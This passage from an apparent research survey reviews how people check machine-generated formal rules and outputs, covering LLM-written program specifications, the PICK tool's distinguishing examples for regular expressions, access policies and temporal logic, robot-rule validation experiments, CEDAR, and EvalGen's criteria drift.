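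With a single prompt, the models wrote faithful specifications in about a quarter of their attempts on faulty programs (676 of 2,709). The verifier accepted a faulty program in 185 attempts, 111 with a misled specification and 74 with a weak one.

The researchers then tried a method in which the model used only the requirement to work out what the program should do, and then used the code. In a further version, the model also revised its specification for up to three rounds, using the verifier's results and a model's judgement of whether to continue.

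| Successful specifications | Single prompt | Requirement first | Requirement first, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs (1,500 attempts) | 277 | 248 | 364 |
| Faulty programs (2,709 attempts) | 676 | 680 | 799 |
| Faulty programs, GPT-5.5 only (903 attempts) | 235 | 256 | 251 |

A correct program counted as a success if the verifier accepted it, and a faulty one if its specification was faithful. Revision helped overall, but not for GPT-5.5 on faulty programs, where the share of faithful specifications peaked after the first round of revision and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that a failed proof can lead a model to change a correct specification to fit the faulty code.

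This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin. The drop from 256 to 251 could easily be chance. The 111 misled specifications came from single prompts, so they show the influence of seeing the code, not the verifier's results. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. They also classified specifications by running test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement and left 303 of GPT-5.5's single-prompt specifications unclassified.

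TiCoder's 2024 version writes its tests from the description and an empty function, so the tests can't copy a faulty program's errors. The model may still misread the description in the same way when it writes the programs and the tests. If every program contains the same misreading, they will all give the same result on the tests that could expose it, and TiCoder will rank those tests last.

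## Distinguishing examples for choosing among formal rules

TiCoder can present only tests that a model has written, so it may never present the input that matters. For some formal languages, software can instead work out exactly where two rules give different results and take an example from there. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) describe PICK, a tool that does this for rules generated by a language model, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. They tested it on regular expressions, access-control policies and linear temporal logic (LTL). A regular expression is a pattern that text either matches or doesn't, such as `a+` for one or more letters a. An access-control policy determines who may do what to which resource, such as who may change a grade. LTL describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually".

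Such rules are easy to generate but hard to check by eye. When Prasad and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a regular expression that recognises valid dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy, it produced

`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$`

and warned that this didn't check whether each combination of day, month and year exists. But the pattern also puts the month first, so it rejects 31-01-2026. A follow-up request for a stricter version produced a much longer pattern that lacks some necessary brackets. It accepts "05" on its own and rejects 05-03-2026. Few people would spot these faults by reading the patterns, but anyone who saw the three strings with the results would know that something was wrong.

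Better models will make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they can't determine what the user wants from an ambiguous request. If a user asks for a pattern that matches "countries of North America", for example, it's unclear whether to include the Caribbean.

### Computing the difference between two rules

Computer scientists call the set of all examples that a rule accepts its language, written L(A) for a rule A. PICK works as follows:

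1. The user describes the rule in plain words, and a language model writes several candidates, usually about four.
2. PICK merges candidates that have the same language. It keeps the different versions, so that the user can choose the most readable one at the end.
3. For two candidates A and B, it computes the examples that A accepts and B rejects, L(A) ∩ ¬L(B), and those that B accepts and A rejects, L(B) ∩ ¬L(A).
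4. It draws short examples from these differences and shows the user two at a time.
5. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it "unsure", and PICK updates every candidate's score.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until one candidate with enough support is left, or none.

In one of the study's tasks, the description says that whenever a red light is on, a blue light will be on then or later. In LTL, the correct rule is "always (if red, then eventually blue)". A faulty candidate leaves out "always", so it applies only to the first step. If the red light first comes on at the second step and the blue light never comes on, the faulty rule accepts the sequence and the correct one rejects it. In step 3, the software can find this sequence without anyone knowing in advance that people tend to forget "always".

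If both differences are empty, the two rules are equivalent. No finite list of tests could establish this for rules that accept infinitely many examples. Unlike He and Dragan's software, which tries to find the most informative example, PICK doesn't always look for it. PICK limits the search to about a second, because users make mistakes anyway and a slightly better question may not be worth the wait.

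Candidate rules can come from several models, from repeated requests to one model, or from deliberate changes to a rule, including changes that reproduce known human mistakes. With only one candidate, a lot of ambiguity in the English can go unnoticed. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used four generators based on language models to translate English into temporal logic. All four rules had the same meaning for 86.7% of the entries in a common benchmark, which average nine words. On sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, they had the same meaning for only 25%.

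### How the votes work

Each verdict can change the score of every candidate.

| User's verdict | Candidates that accept the example | Candidates that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | one upvote | one downvote |
| Reject | one downvote | no change |
| Unsure | no change | no change |

PICK eliminates a candidate after two downvotes, so one mistake can't remove the right rule. In pilot studies with a limit of one, many participants eliminated every candidate. The share who did so fell by an average of 27% when the researchers raised the limit to two. PICK lowers the limit if two candidates don't differ enough to reach it. For example, `a*` (any number of a's, including none) and `a+` differ only on the empty string, so that difference can give either of them at most one downvote.

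To win, a candidate needs at least one upvote, which it gets when the user approves an example it accepts. A rejection never counts as an upvote, because a candidate could then win only because the user rejected what the others accept. For instance, a pattern that matches nothing would be consistent with every rejection.

Because of the limit of two, PICK keeps a correct rule even if the user gets one verdict wrong, while TiCoder allows no mistakes. If the user is right 90% of the time, a correct rule has a 92% chance of surviving five verdicts in PICK, compared with 59% in TiCoder. In PICK, that chance falls to 58% after 14 verdicts, unless the user goes back and corrects a mistake.

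### A run with Unix file paths

In an example from the paper, a user asks for a pattern that matches Unix file paths, and the model writes four candidates, R1 to R4. Each cell gives a candidate's upvotes and downvotes so far.

| Example | Verdict | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| `../a/` | accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | 0 up, 2 down (out) | 2 up, 0 down |
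| `/a` | accept | 2 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down (out) | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |
| `//` | reject | 2 up, 2 down (out) | 1 up, 2 down | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |

R3 rejects both of the first two paths, so it is eliminated after one round. In the second round, `/a` eliminates R2 and `//` eliminates R1, which leaves R4. PICK keeps scoring eliminated candidates because the user may change an earlier verdict and bring one back.

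With a limit of one downvote, R4 would have won after two examples, so the extra protection doubled the number of questions. That protection may have been worthwhile, because most Unix systems treat `//` as another way to write the top directory, and a user who knew this might have accepted it. R1 and R4 would then have had one downvote each, and PICK would have continued presenting examples.

### When no candidate is left

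A run can end with one winner or with no candidates. It can also fail to reach either result if the user's verdicts contradict each other without producing the scores needed to select or eliminate the remaining candidates.

Having no candidates left is a useful warning that accepting the model's first answer would have been risky. The user may have misjudged an example, which they can look for in the list of past verdicts at the bottom of the screen. The description may have been poor, or the model may have failed to write a correct rule from a good description. Or the user may not have known what they wanted, and judged similar examples by different standards.

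The user can then rewrite the description. PICK keeps the earlier verdicts, sends them to the model and applies them to the new candidates. This combines two kinds of revision, since the user changes the wording and the old verdicts limit what the new wording can produce.

PICK won't always give this warning when it should. If all four date patterns leave out 29 February, that date won't appear in any difference between them. When only one candidate remains but has too few upvotes, PICK draws more examples from what that candidate accepts and what it rejects, and these might happen to include 29 February. But the default requirement is only one upvote, so the last candidate will often have enough already and PICK won't draw more examples.

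### Studies with text patterns and access policies

Prasad and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, with 50 people in each condition. All had some programming experience. Those who judged patterns had at least seen regular expressions, and those who judged policies knew Boolean logic (reasoning with "and", "or" and "not").

For both languages, a control group read the candidate rules and picked one, or said that none was correct. A second group judged examples with the rules in view, and a third judged examples without seeing the rules. The table shows how many people in each group ended with the correct rule. For the task that had no correct candidate, it shows how many ended with no rule. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group (p < 0.05, chi-squared test).

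| Task | Rules only | Examples and rules | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a b in every even position | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The differences for words and dates are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for all four comparisons). The other starred results are weaker (p-values between 0.005 and 0.043), and none would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for 14 comparisons. Still, accuracy was higher with examples on every task. For the policies, it averaged 44% with rules only and about 66% with examples.

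In the word task, 19 people in the control group chose a pattern that looks right but matches only words of even length. Seeing one three-letter word, such as "aba", would have revealed the error. Even among the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions, none got both words and dates right.

Results for variable names may have improved little because some examples were easy to misjudge. The description allowed names that start with a letter or an underscore, and one faulty candidate differed from the correct one only on names made entirely of underscores. Someone who has never seen a variable called "_" might well reject it, although the description allows it. People can therefore misjudge an example that shows exactly where two rules differ.

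Seeing the rules made no significant difference to people who judged examples, but 44 of 50 in each group thought it was or would be useful.

### When no candidate was right

The date task tested whether people noticed that every candidate was wrong. Only 13 of the 50 people in the control group did. The most popular choice, with 19 votes, was a long pattern that gave January 30 days and April 31. Among participants who saw examples, about two thirds eliminated all the candidates.

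That figure probably overstates how well examples help people recognise a bad set. In the policy tasks, which all had a correct candidate, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the control group to reject every candidate. Doing so was an error in these tasks, though it counted as a success on dates. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test it for significance. They note that people who reject everything at least know they have no answer, whereas somebody who picks a nearly correct policy may not find out until it lets the wrong person in.

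The studies also required four upvotes for a win, while the released tool's default is one. The last remaining candidate therefore had to pass more checks than it would under the default, which should have made a bad candidate easier to catch.

### Novices and trained participants on temporal logic

In the LTL study, Prasad and colleagues compared 50 people they did not expect to know LTL with trained participants from two earlier studies, rather than with a control group of their own. One of those earlier studies, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), found that people made many errors when translating English into LTL. The candidates were rules that the trained participants had written, including a correct one for each task. The novices judged only pictures of sequences in which red, green and blue lights went on and off, and never saw the rules.

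Novices ended with the correct rule in 84 of 150 attempts (56%). The trained participants had written a correct rule in 104 of 240 attempts (43%) in one study and 59 of 134 (44%) in the other. Results for individual tasks come from the study data, Prasad, Austen and colleagues' *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)* (2026). An odds ratio above 1 means the novices did better.

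| Task | Candidates | Odds ratio against each earlier study | Median verdicts by novices who were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on exactly once | 9 | 6.27 and 6.38 | 14 |
| Red may start on, then goes off for good | 7 | 1.64 and 1.18 | 16 |
| Blue follows red | 3 | 0.47 and 0.64 | 8 |

The difference was significant only on the first task (p < 0.001 against both studies). On the third, the novices did worse, but not significantly. The researchers also tested whether novices were at most 10 percentage points worse than trained participants. The overall comparison confirmed this, but only three of the six comparisons for individual tasks did, and the other three were inconclusive. The overall result therefore depends heavily on one task.

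Trained participants had to write a rule, while novices had to recognise right and wrong sequences, with a correct rule guaranteed to be among the candidates. This makes the comparison unfair to the trained group as a test of understanding. It is more relevant to deciding how to get a correct rule, because someone who doesn't know LTL can use PICK, provided that the model has written a correct candidate.

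None of these studies tested whether people revise a description well. Participants received the descriptions and had to judge examples by them, not by their own intuition, and the researchers left out badly worded requests. The studies had no group that judged randomly chosen examples, so the gains could come from judging any examples, or from spending longer on the task (the researchers had no reliable timings). The study of regular expressions used an earlier, less efficient way of choosing examples.

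### Why PICK shows two examples at once

Prasad and colleagues base the design on research in cognitive science. People generally understand an abstract idea better when they start from concrete examples, and find it easier to recognise a good example than to come up with one. James and Eleanor Gibson's 1955 work on perceptual learning also suggests that people notice finer differences when they see similar things side by side, such as wines at a tasting.

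PICK only partly follows this advice. Ideally, the two examples in a pair would differ in one relevant feature, but PICK chooses them based on which candidates accept them, so they may differ in several. The studies also didn't compare pairs with single examples.

A computed example can also separate two rules without showing the user why the difference matters. One pattern may accept the date 10-10-2012 while another rejects it, but that date doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first, as 22-04-2012 does. PICK therefore also prompts the language model for examples and lets users edit the ones they see.

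### Languages and examples that don't suit the method

PICK needs a language in which software can decide whether a rule accepts an example, tell whether two rules are equivalent, and generate examples that one rule accepts and the other rejects. General-purpose programming languages don't meet these conditions, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Access-policy languages meet them only if the software limits the number of people and resources it considers.

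SQL, the standard language for database queries, fails for the same reason as general-purpose programs, but Prasad and colleagues see a bigger obstacle in checking the results. A query has a result only for a particular database, so the user has to check a table of results against the tables in that database. APEL, a system by Zhong, Snell and colleagues, asks users about the results of candidate queries on small databases. Even with small databases, people found it hard to judge totals and other results that required calculation.

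Large rules needn't cause this problem. A policy may cover hundreds of roles, but each example is still one person's request to do one thing. However, even a short example can require expert knowledge. In *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), a model writes a rule for network routing, and the user has to decide where it goes in an existing list. A tool compares placing the rule at the top with placing it at the bottom, then shows a route for which the results differ. The route in the paper has eight fields, including "AS Path" and "Local Preference", so only somebody who knows networks could say which result is right.

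### Searching millions of rules

The right rule may not be among the four candidates. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) instead starts from every temporal rule up to a chosen size and keeps those that fit the user's verdicts so far, which can number in the millions. The software compares its current best rule with a rival, and the user judges a sequence that only one of them accepts. The user also answers plain-language questions about what is wrong, such as whether something required is missing.

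In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The software's best rule allows the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver", which the user rejects. The software finds the intended rule after 16 verdicts, or 20 without the plain-language hint. It found all 36 target rules, using on average fewer than seven verdicts beyond the ten it started with.

These tests simulated the user with a program that never made a mistake. A wrong verdict from a real person would permanently remove the intended rule, as in TiCoder. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with unreliable verdicts to later work.

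Saha and colleagues also compute sequences on which rules differ, but they have language models judge them against the original text. The models then revise their rules to reduce the disagreement. For 89 of 106 sections of Virginia's driving law, the resulting rule met a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Model judges can't settle a real ambiguity. An instruction in one benchmark tells a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. The benchmark's answer allows the robot to pass through the second place on its way to the first. Saha and colleagues think the word "first" forbids this. The person who gave the instruction could settle the question by judging one such route.

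### Counterexamples that train an automaton

A person can also supply the examples instead of judging them. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) takes this approach for an agent that plays Minecraft under standing rules such as "sleep at night". It represents each rule as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each event can move the automaton to another state, and its final state determines whether it accepts the sequence of events.

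CEDAR has a language model choose the relevant events from a list of 1,429 actions, objects and conditions. It then asks the model whether various sequences comply with the instruction, and builds an automaton from the answers. If the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects a sequence, a person can supply that sequence as a counterexample by marking up a recorded run, demonstrating the right behaviour or writing out the events. CEDAR then corrects the automaton, and the person's verdict overrides the model's answer for that sequence.

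The rule "sleep at night" took eight human counterexamples, "mine minerals only at night" took five, and "stay in the windswept forest" took four. One of the researchers supplied all of them, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many an ordinary user would need. A wrong counterexample also teaches the wrong rule. If somebody marks a run as a violation because the agent fought off a monster before going to bed, the automaton may learn to forbid self-defence at night. Chen and colleagues didn't test how CEDAR copes with wrong or conflicting counterexamples.

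Once CEDAR has an automaton for the rule, it can combine that automaton with one for a skill such as mining diamonds. The combined automaton accepts only sequences that both accept, so the rule applies at every step. In five trials, the agent found a diamond and obeyed the sleep rule every time, though with so few trials its true success rate could be as low as 48%. Four versions of agents that write their own programs never managed both, even with an added check for the rule, because a program could keep running into the night before the check took effect. It is unclear how much the human counterexamples contributed, because the paper lists eight for this rule but reports none in the comparison with program-writing agents.

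The guarantee covers the rule that CEDAR has learned, which may not be the one the user meant. If the list of events lacks a condition the user cares about, the automaton can't represent it, just as He and Dragan's software can't ask about a missing feature. The user also has to notice a mistake before correcting it, which is harder than judging an example that PICK has found. The two approaches could work together, since software can compute the difference between two automata. After each correction, it could show the user a sequence that the old automaton accepted and the new one rejects, which might reveal that the agent can no longer defend itself.

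## Robot rules in temporal logic that people misjudged even with example paths

The PICK tool of Prasad and colleagues finds examples that separate two rules, and people only have to judge them. In two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, participants saw one rule for a robot and had the harder task of working out for themselves whether anything it allowed would go wrong. They did badly in the first experiment. In the second, some participants had to draw example paths before answering, which made no significant difference.

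### A short rule in signal temporal logic

The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measurements and time limits to operators like those of linear temporal logic (LTL). G[0,30] means "always, from time 0 to time 30", and F[0,30] means "at least once from time 0 to time 30".

Here is an invented example. A robot starts at x = 1, y = 5 on a grid. It wins if it reaches x = 8, y = 5 within 30 steps and never comes within one square of an opponent, who stands still at x = 5, y = 2. Somebody proposes this rule:

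- In words: ALWAYS from time 0 to time 30 (y > 2) AND EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (x = 8 AND y = 5)
- In symbols: G[0,30](y > 2) ∧ F[0,30](x = 8 ∧ y = 5)

The rule makes the robot reach its goal and keeps it out of the opponent's row. But it allows the robot to walk along row 3, right beside the opponent, and lose. Changing "y > 2" to "y > 3" would prevent this.

In both experiments, a rule was valid if every path that complied with it won. A rule that allowed even one losing path was too permissive and therefore invalid. A valid rule could still be too strict. For example, "y > 4" would also be valid here, although it rules out the harmless row 4. The experiments therefore didn't test whether people notice that a rule is too strict, except in the extreme case where no path complies.

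### People who judged rules without drawing paths

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people about a simple game of capture the flag, in which blue agents had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each person judged 30 of 60 pairs of map and rule, answering that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed the blue team to lose. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

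Half of the 60 rules were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants erred toward "valid", usually judging valid rules correctly and rules that allowed a loss incorrectly. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, much like the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha described.

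The researchers presented the rules in three ways: as a formula, as English text with each condition on its own line, and as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The rules weren't long either, at 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they amounted to no more than a paragraph of text.

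Familiarity with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) correlated only weakly with score (0.28). The 13 people who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts rarely check rules by hand, and suggest that practice in breaking rules, as auditors get, might be more useful than practice in writing them.

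These results matter because researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can understand it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it with anyone other than the papers' own authors.

### Why people misread temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying misreadings of linear temporal logic (LTL) after two of them attended a robot planning talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL. The team then surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When translating short formulas into English, the students got 23% wrong in one round and 24% in another, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Writing formulas from English was harder, with students getting 47% wrong in both rounds and researchers 28%.

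Many of the errors followed a pattern.

| Rule | Common misreading | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Red until green | Green may never come on | Green has to come on at some point |
| Red until green | Red has to go off when green comes on | Red may stay on |
| If red is on, it is on three steps later | This applies whenever red is on | This applies only to the first step, because there is no "always" |
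| Always, if red is on, it is off at the next step and on at the one after | Red blinks forever | A red light that never comes on also complies |

Some of these misreadings would be reasonable in ordinary English. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", which most people would take to mean that the motor then stops. But "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't suggest that the robot has to leave as soon as it's charged. The logical "until" has the same meaning in both cases and never requires the first condition to end. This may be part of why translating rules into English didn't help Siu and colleagues' participants, since people reading English tend to fill in what a sensible speaker would have meant.

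Standard LTL describes sequences that go on forever, but a robot's run ends. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues studied the finite version as well and found that people misread both, and that even experts make mistakes. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe software that uses the catalogue of misreadings to drill learners on the operators they get wrong.

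Misreading can explain only part of the poor performance. Most of the answers in Greenman and colleagues' reading task were correct, and those formulas were about single lights going on and off. Somebody who reads a robot's rule correctly still has to think through every path it allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of Greenman's data in which people judged whether a single given sequence satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy than in their own study. The comparison is rough because Greenman's participants had some training and only two possible answers. They also found it harder to recognise a sequence that didn't comply, which suggests the same bias.

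Greenman and colleagues thought that people might have avoided the blinking-light error if they had also had to produce one sequence that satisfied the formula and one that didn't. The second experiment at Lincoln Laboratory tested a similar approach.

### Drawing paths before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, recruited 55 people, who each judged ten rules as valid or invalid. In the game, which was like the invented example above, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of opponents that stood still. The rules had 43 to 97 symbols, about twice as many as in the first experiment, and used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY.

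The control group only had to say whether a rule was valid. The other two groups had to draw paths first. To call a rule valid, a participant had to draw three paths that complied with the rule and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one path that complied and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that didn't comply with the rule. The other group drew paths without this check.

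| | No drawing | Drawing, unchecked | Drawing, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| People left out because they gave up | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average accuracy (standard deviation) | 62% (13) | 66% (16) | 67% (16) |
| Average time in minutes | 20 | 36 | 40 |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them weren't significant (p = 0.453). Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, and it didn't significantly improve how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Another four people drew unchecked paths while thinking aloud, but the researchers excluded their answers from the analysis.

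Many of the paths that participants drew as examples of the rule broke it. In the unchecked group, 34% did, sometimes by a single time step and sometimes because the participant had ignored a whole condition. In the checked group, the software rejected 108 of the 506 paths.

Two scoring decisions may have hidden some benefit. After three failed attempts in a row, people in the checked group could give up on a question and guess, but Hurley and colleagues counted the guess as wrong even if it was right. This happened on only 8 of 160 questions, so it could have lowered the group's accuracy by at most about five percentage points. The researchers also decided after the experiment who had given up altogether and excluded them, using different criteria for each group. For controls, the criterion was averaging less than a minute per question. They removed nearly a quarter of the controls but only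 one person from the checked group, so the remaining controls may have been unusually diligent.

Unlike Siu and colleagues, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules. This makes the evidence for an affirmation bias less consistent than it appeared from the first experiment alone.

### One losing path refutes a rule, but three winning paths don't confirm it

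A rule is valid only if every complying path wins, so one complying path that loses refutes it. Winning paths can't confirm it unless they cover every possibility. In the invented example, a participant could draw one path along each of rows 4, 5 and 6. All three comply and win, so they meet the requirement for answering "valid", even though the rule is not valid.

When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly answered "valid" were more likely to have drawn paths that complied with it than people who correctly answered "invalid". Answering "valid" required drawing three winning paths, which were easy to find. Some of the people who answered "invalid" had probably drawn a losing path that broke the rule, which doesn't show that the rule is invalid.

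Larger random samples can provide some confirmation. Suppose 5% of the paths a rule allows would lose. Three random paths would still all win 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), but 59 would all win less than 5% of the time. Roy and Huang's software ends with such a check, testing its final rule on fresh sequences. Passing makes a high error rate unlikely but doesn't prove the rule is exactly right, and a rare failure may be the one that matters. Participants' own drawings are weaker evidence than random paths, because people who want to answer "valid" try to draw winning paths.

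In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) prove that for most versions of LTL over finite sequences, there are rules that no finite set of examples can single out, even if it includes both good and bad ones. For instance, "the robot eventually reaches the goal" and "the robot reaches the goal within n steps" give the same result on every example in a finite set if n is larger than the length of the longest one.

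A limit of 30 steps on a small grid avoids that problem by making the number of paths finite. But with four possible moves per step, there are still about 10¹⁸ sequences of moves. A person working by hand has to guess which of them to check, although software can search them efficiently.

### Possible reasons for the null result

Participants had to find the losing path themselves, whereas He and Dragan's software and PICK find revealing examples for people. People who misread a rule also rely on that misreading when they draw paths. Someone who thinks "y > 2" keeps the robot at a safe distance won't think of trying row 3. The automatic check could reject a path that broke the rule, but it couldn't show people an allowed path they hadn't thought of.

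This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, since no group received ready-made paths. The rules were also long, and participants had to accept or reject a single rule, although Siu and colleagues had suggested letting people choose which of several rules is valid to avoid the bias towards saying yes. The experiment lasted one session, whereas the classroom studies that found strong benefits from similar exercises often lasted a semester or more.

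The groups were also small. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of -6 to +16 percentage points for the benefit of drawing with a check, so drawing may have been useless or fairly helpful. Even a 16-point benefit would leave people wrong about one rule in five. Hurley and colleagues consider the 60% to 70% accuracy they measured unacceptable for most practical uses.

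The wording of the rules probably also made the task harder. The researchers stated every condition as a fixed position on the grid. They avoided rules such as "always stay more than two squares from the opponent and eventually reach the goal" because these would have been trivial to check. People who write rules for real robots can sometimes use the terms they care about, which leaves them less to work out.

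One participant found a good way to look for refutations: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get itself caught, the participant considered whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search this way, or recruiting lawyers and compliance officers, who look for such cases at work.

They also suggest having software show people edge cases. In STL, software can measure how close a path comes to breaking a rule. For "always y > 2", this margin is the smallest value of y - 2 along the path, so it is 3 for a path along row 5 and 1 for a path that dips into row 3. Software that looked for complying paths with the smallest margin would find the walk past the opponent, and most people would see at once what was wrong with it.

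Nobody seems to have tested this idea with people yet. It would also miss some faults, because the margin depends only on what the rule mentions. If the rule were just "eventually reach the goal", the path closest to breaking it might arrive at the last moment, far from the opponent.

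## Language-model outputs that changed graders' criteria

In the Lincoln Laboratory experiments, a rule was valid if every path it allowed would win, whatever the participants thought of it. By contrast, someone grading a language model's writing usually decides what counts as good, and may decide differently after reading a few outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's outputs.

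### How EvalGen matches checks to grades

A developer who runs one prompt on thousands of inputs gets more text than anyone can read, but automatic checks can pass or fail each output instead. A check may be a short program, which is good at counting words, or an instruction to a second language model, which is better at judging something like tone. Together the checks specify what good output is, so they can be too permissive or too strict.

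With EvalGen, the developer builds them in these steps:

1. The developer runs the prompt on a set of inputs. They can then ask for suggested criteria, write their own, or grade at least five outputs first.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain language. The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria, and chooses a program or a judge for each.
3. GPT-4 writes candidate checks for each criterion, usually several, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs.
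4. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that look bad according to the checks so far and outputs that look good.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the grades, then shows a report card.
6. The developer can look through a table of every output and the result of every check.

The report card gives two figures for the whole set of checks:

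coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one check / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one check / all good outputs

"Good" and "bad" here are the developer's own grades. EvalGen combines the two figures into one score:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 - false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 - false failure rate)

A set of checks that fails everything has perfect coverage, but its false failure rate is 1, so its alignment is 0.

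### A small comparison with a fully automatic tool

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that does not ask anyone which criteria matter. They used two tasks, extracting information from 84 doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details and writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
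|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

EvalGen did at least as well as SPADE with fewer checks, and it used only 16 grades per task, while SPADE had all of them. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria, so the comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary user would choose them. The results were also poor in absolute terms. The medical checks missed two thirds of the bad outputs, and the product checks rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions.

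### What changed as people graded

Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. They started with 100 tweets and a prompt instructing GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria in both ways Shankar and colleagues describe. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Adding criteria was awkward in EvalGen because they had to finish the whole process and start again. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they gave a thumbs down to any output with an entity that wasn't one. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that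 most entities were proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. One participant hadn't considered whether the model should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and had to rethink the hashtag rule after seeing some outputs that kept the hashtag and others that dropped it. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," they said. Another, who had chosen criteria before grading, thought EvalGen should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.

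Two people could also mean different things by the same criterion. For "no hashtags", EvalGen gave two participants the same program, which looked for the # character. This suited the participant who wanted "Nike" without the symbol, but not the one who wanted the model to ignore hashtags altogether. Grading more outputs couldn't fix this, because all the candidate programs were based on the same misreading.

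Participants generally liked EvalGen as a starting point, and eight of the nine were pleased with the suggested criteria. They were divided on whether the checks matched their grades, answering 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Shankar and colleagues think some ratings were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria while grading.

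### How old grades can preserve an old standard

Drift also affects which checks EvalGen selects. Suppose a user grades ten outputs with three entities each. In six outputs, all three entities are proper nouns. In two, none are, and in the last two, which are mixed, two of the three are. The user starts by requiring all entities to be proper nouns and marks the first mixed output as bad. They then decide that "most" is enough and mark the second mixed output as good, but don't regrade the first. EvalGen has two candidate checks, one for each version of the rule.

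| | Check for "all" | Check for "most" |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| False failure rate | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Alignment | 0.92 | 0.80 |

EvalGen would keep the check for "all", which the user no longer wants. If the user corrected the earlier grade, the check for "most" would score 1 and the check for "all" would score 0.86. Several participants went back and changed their grades, but another twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

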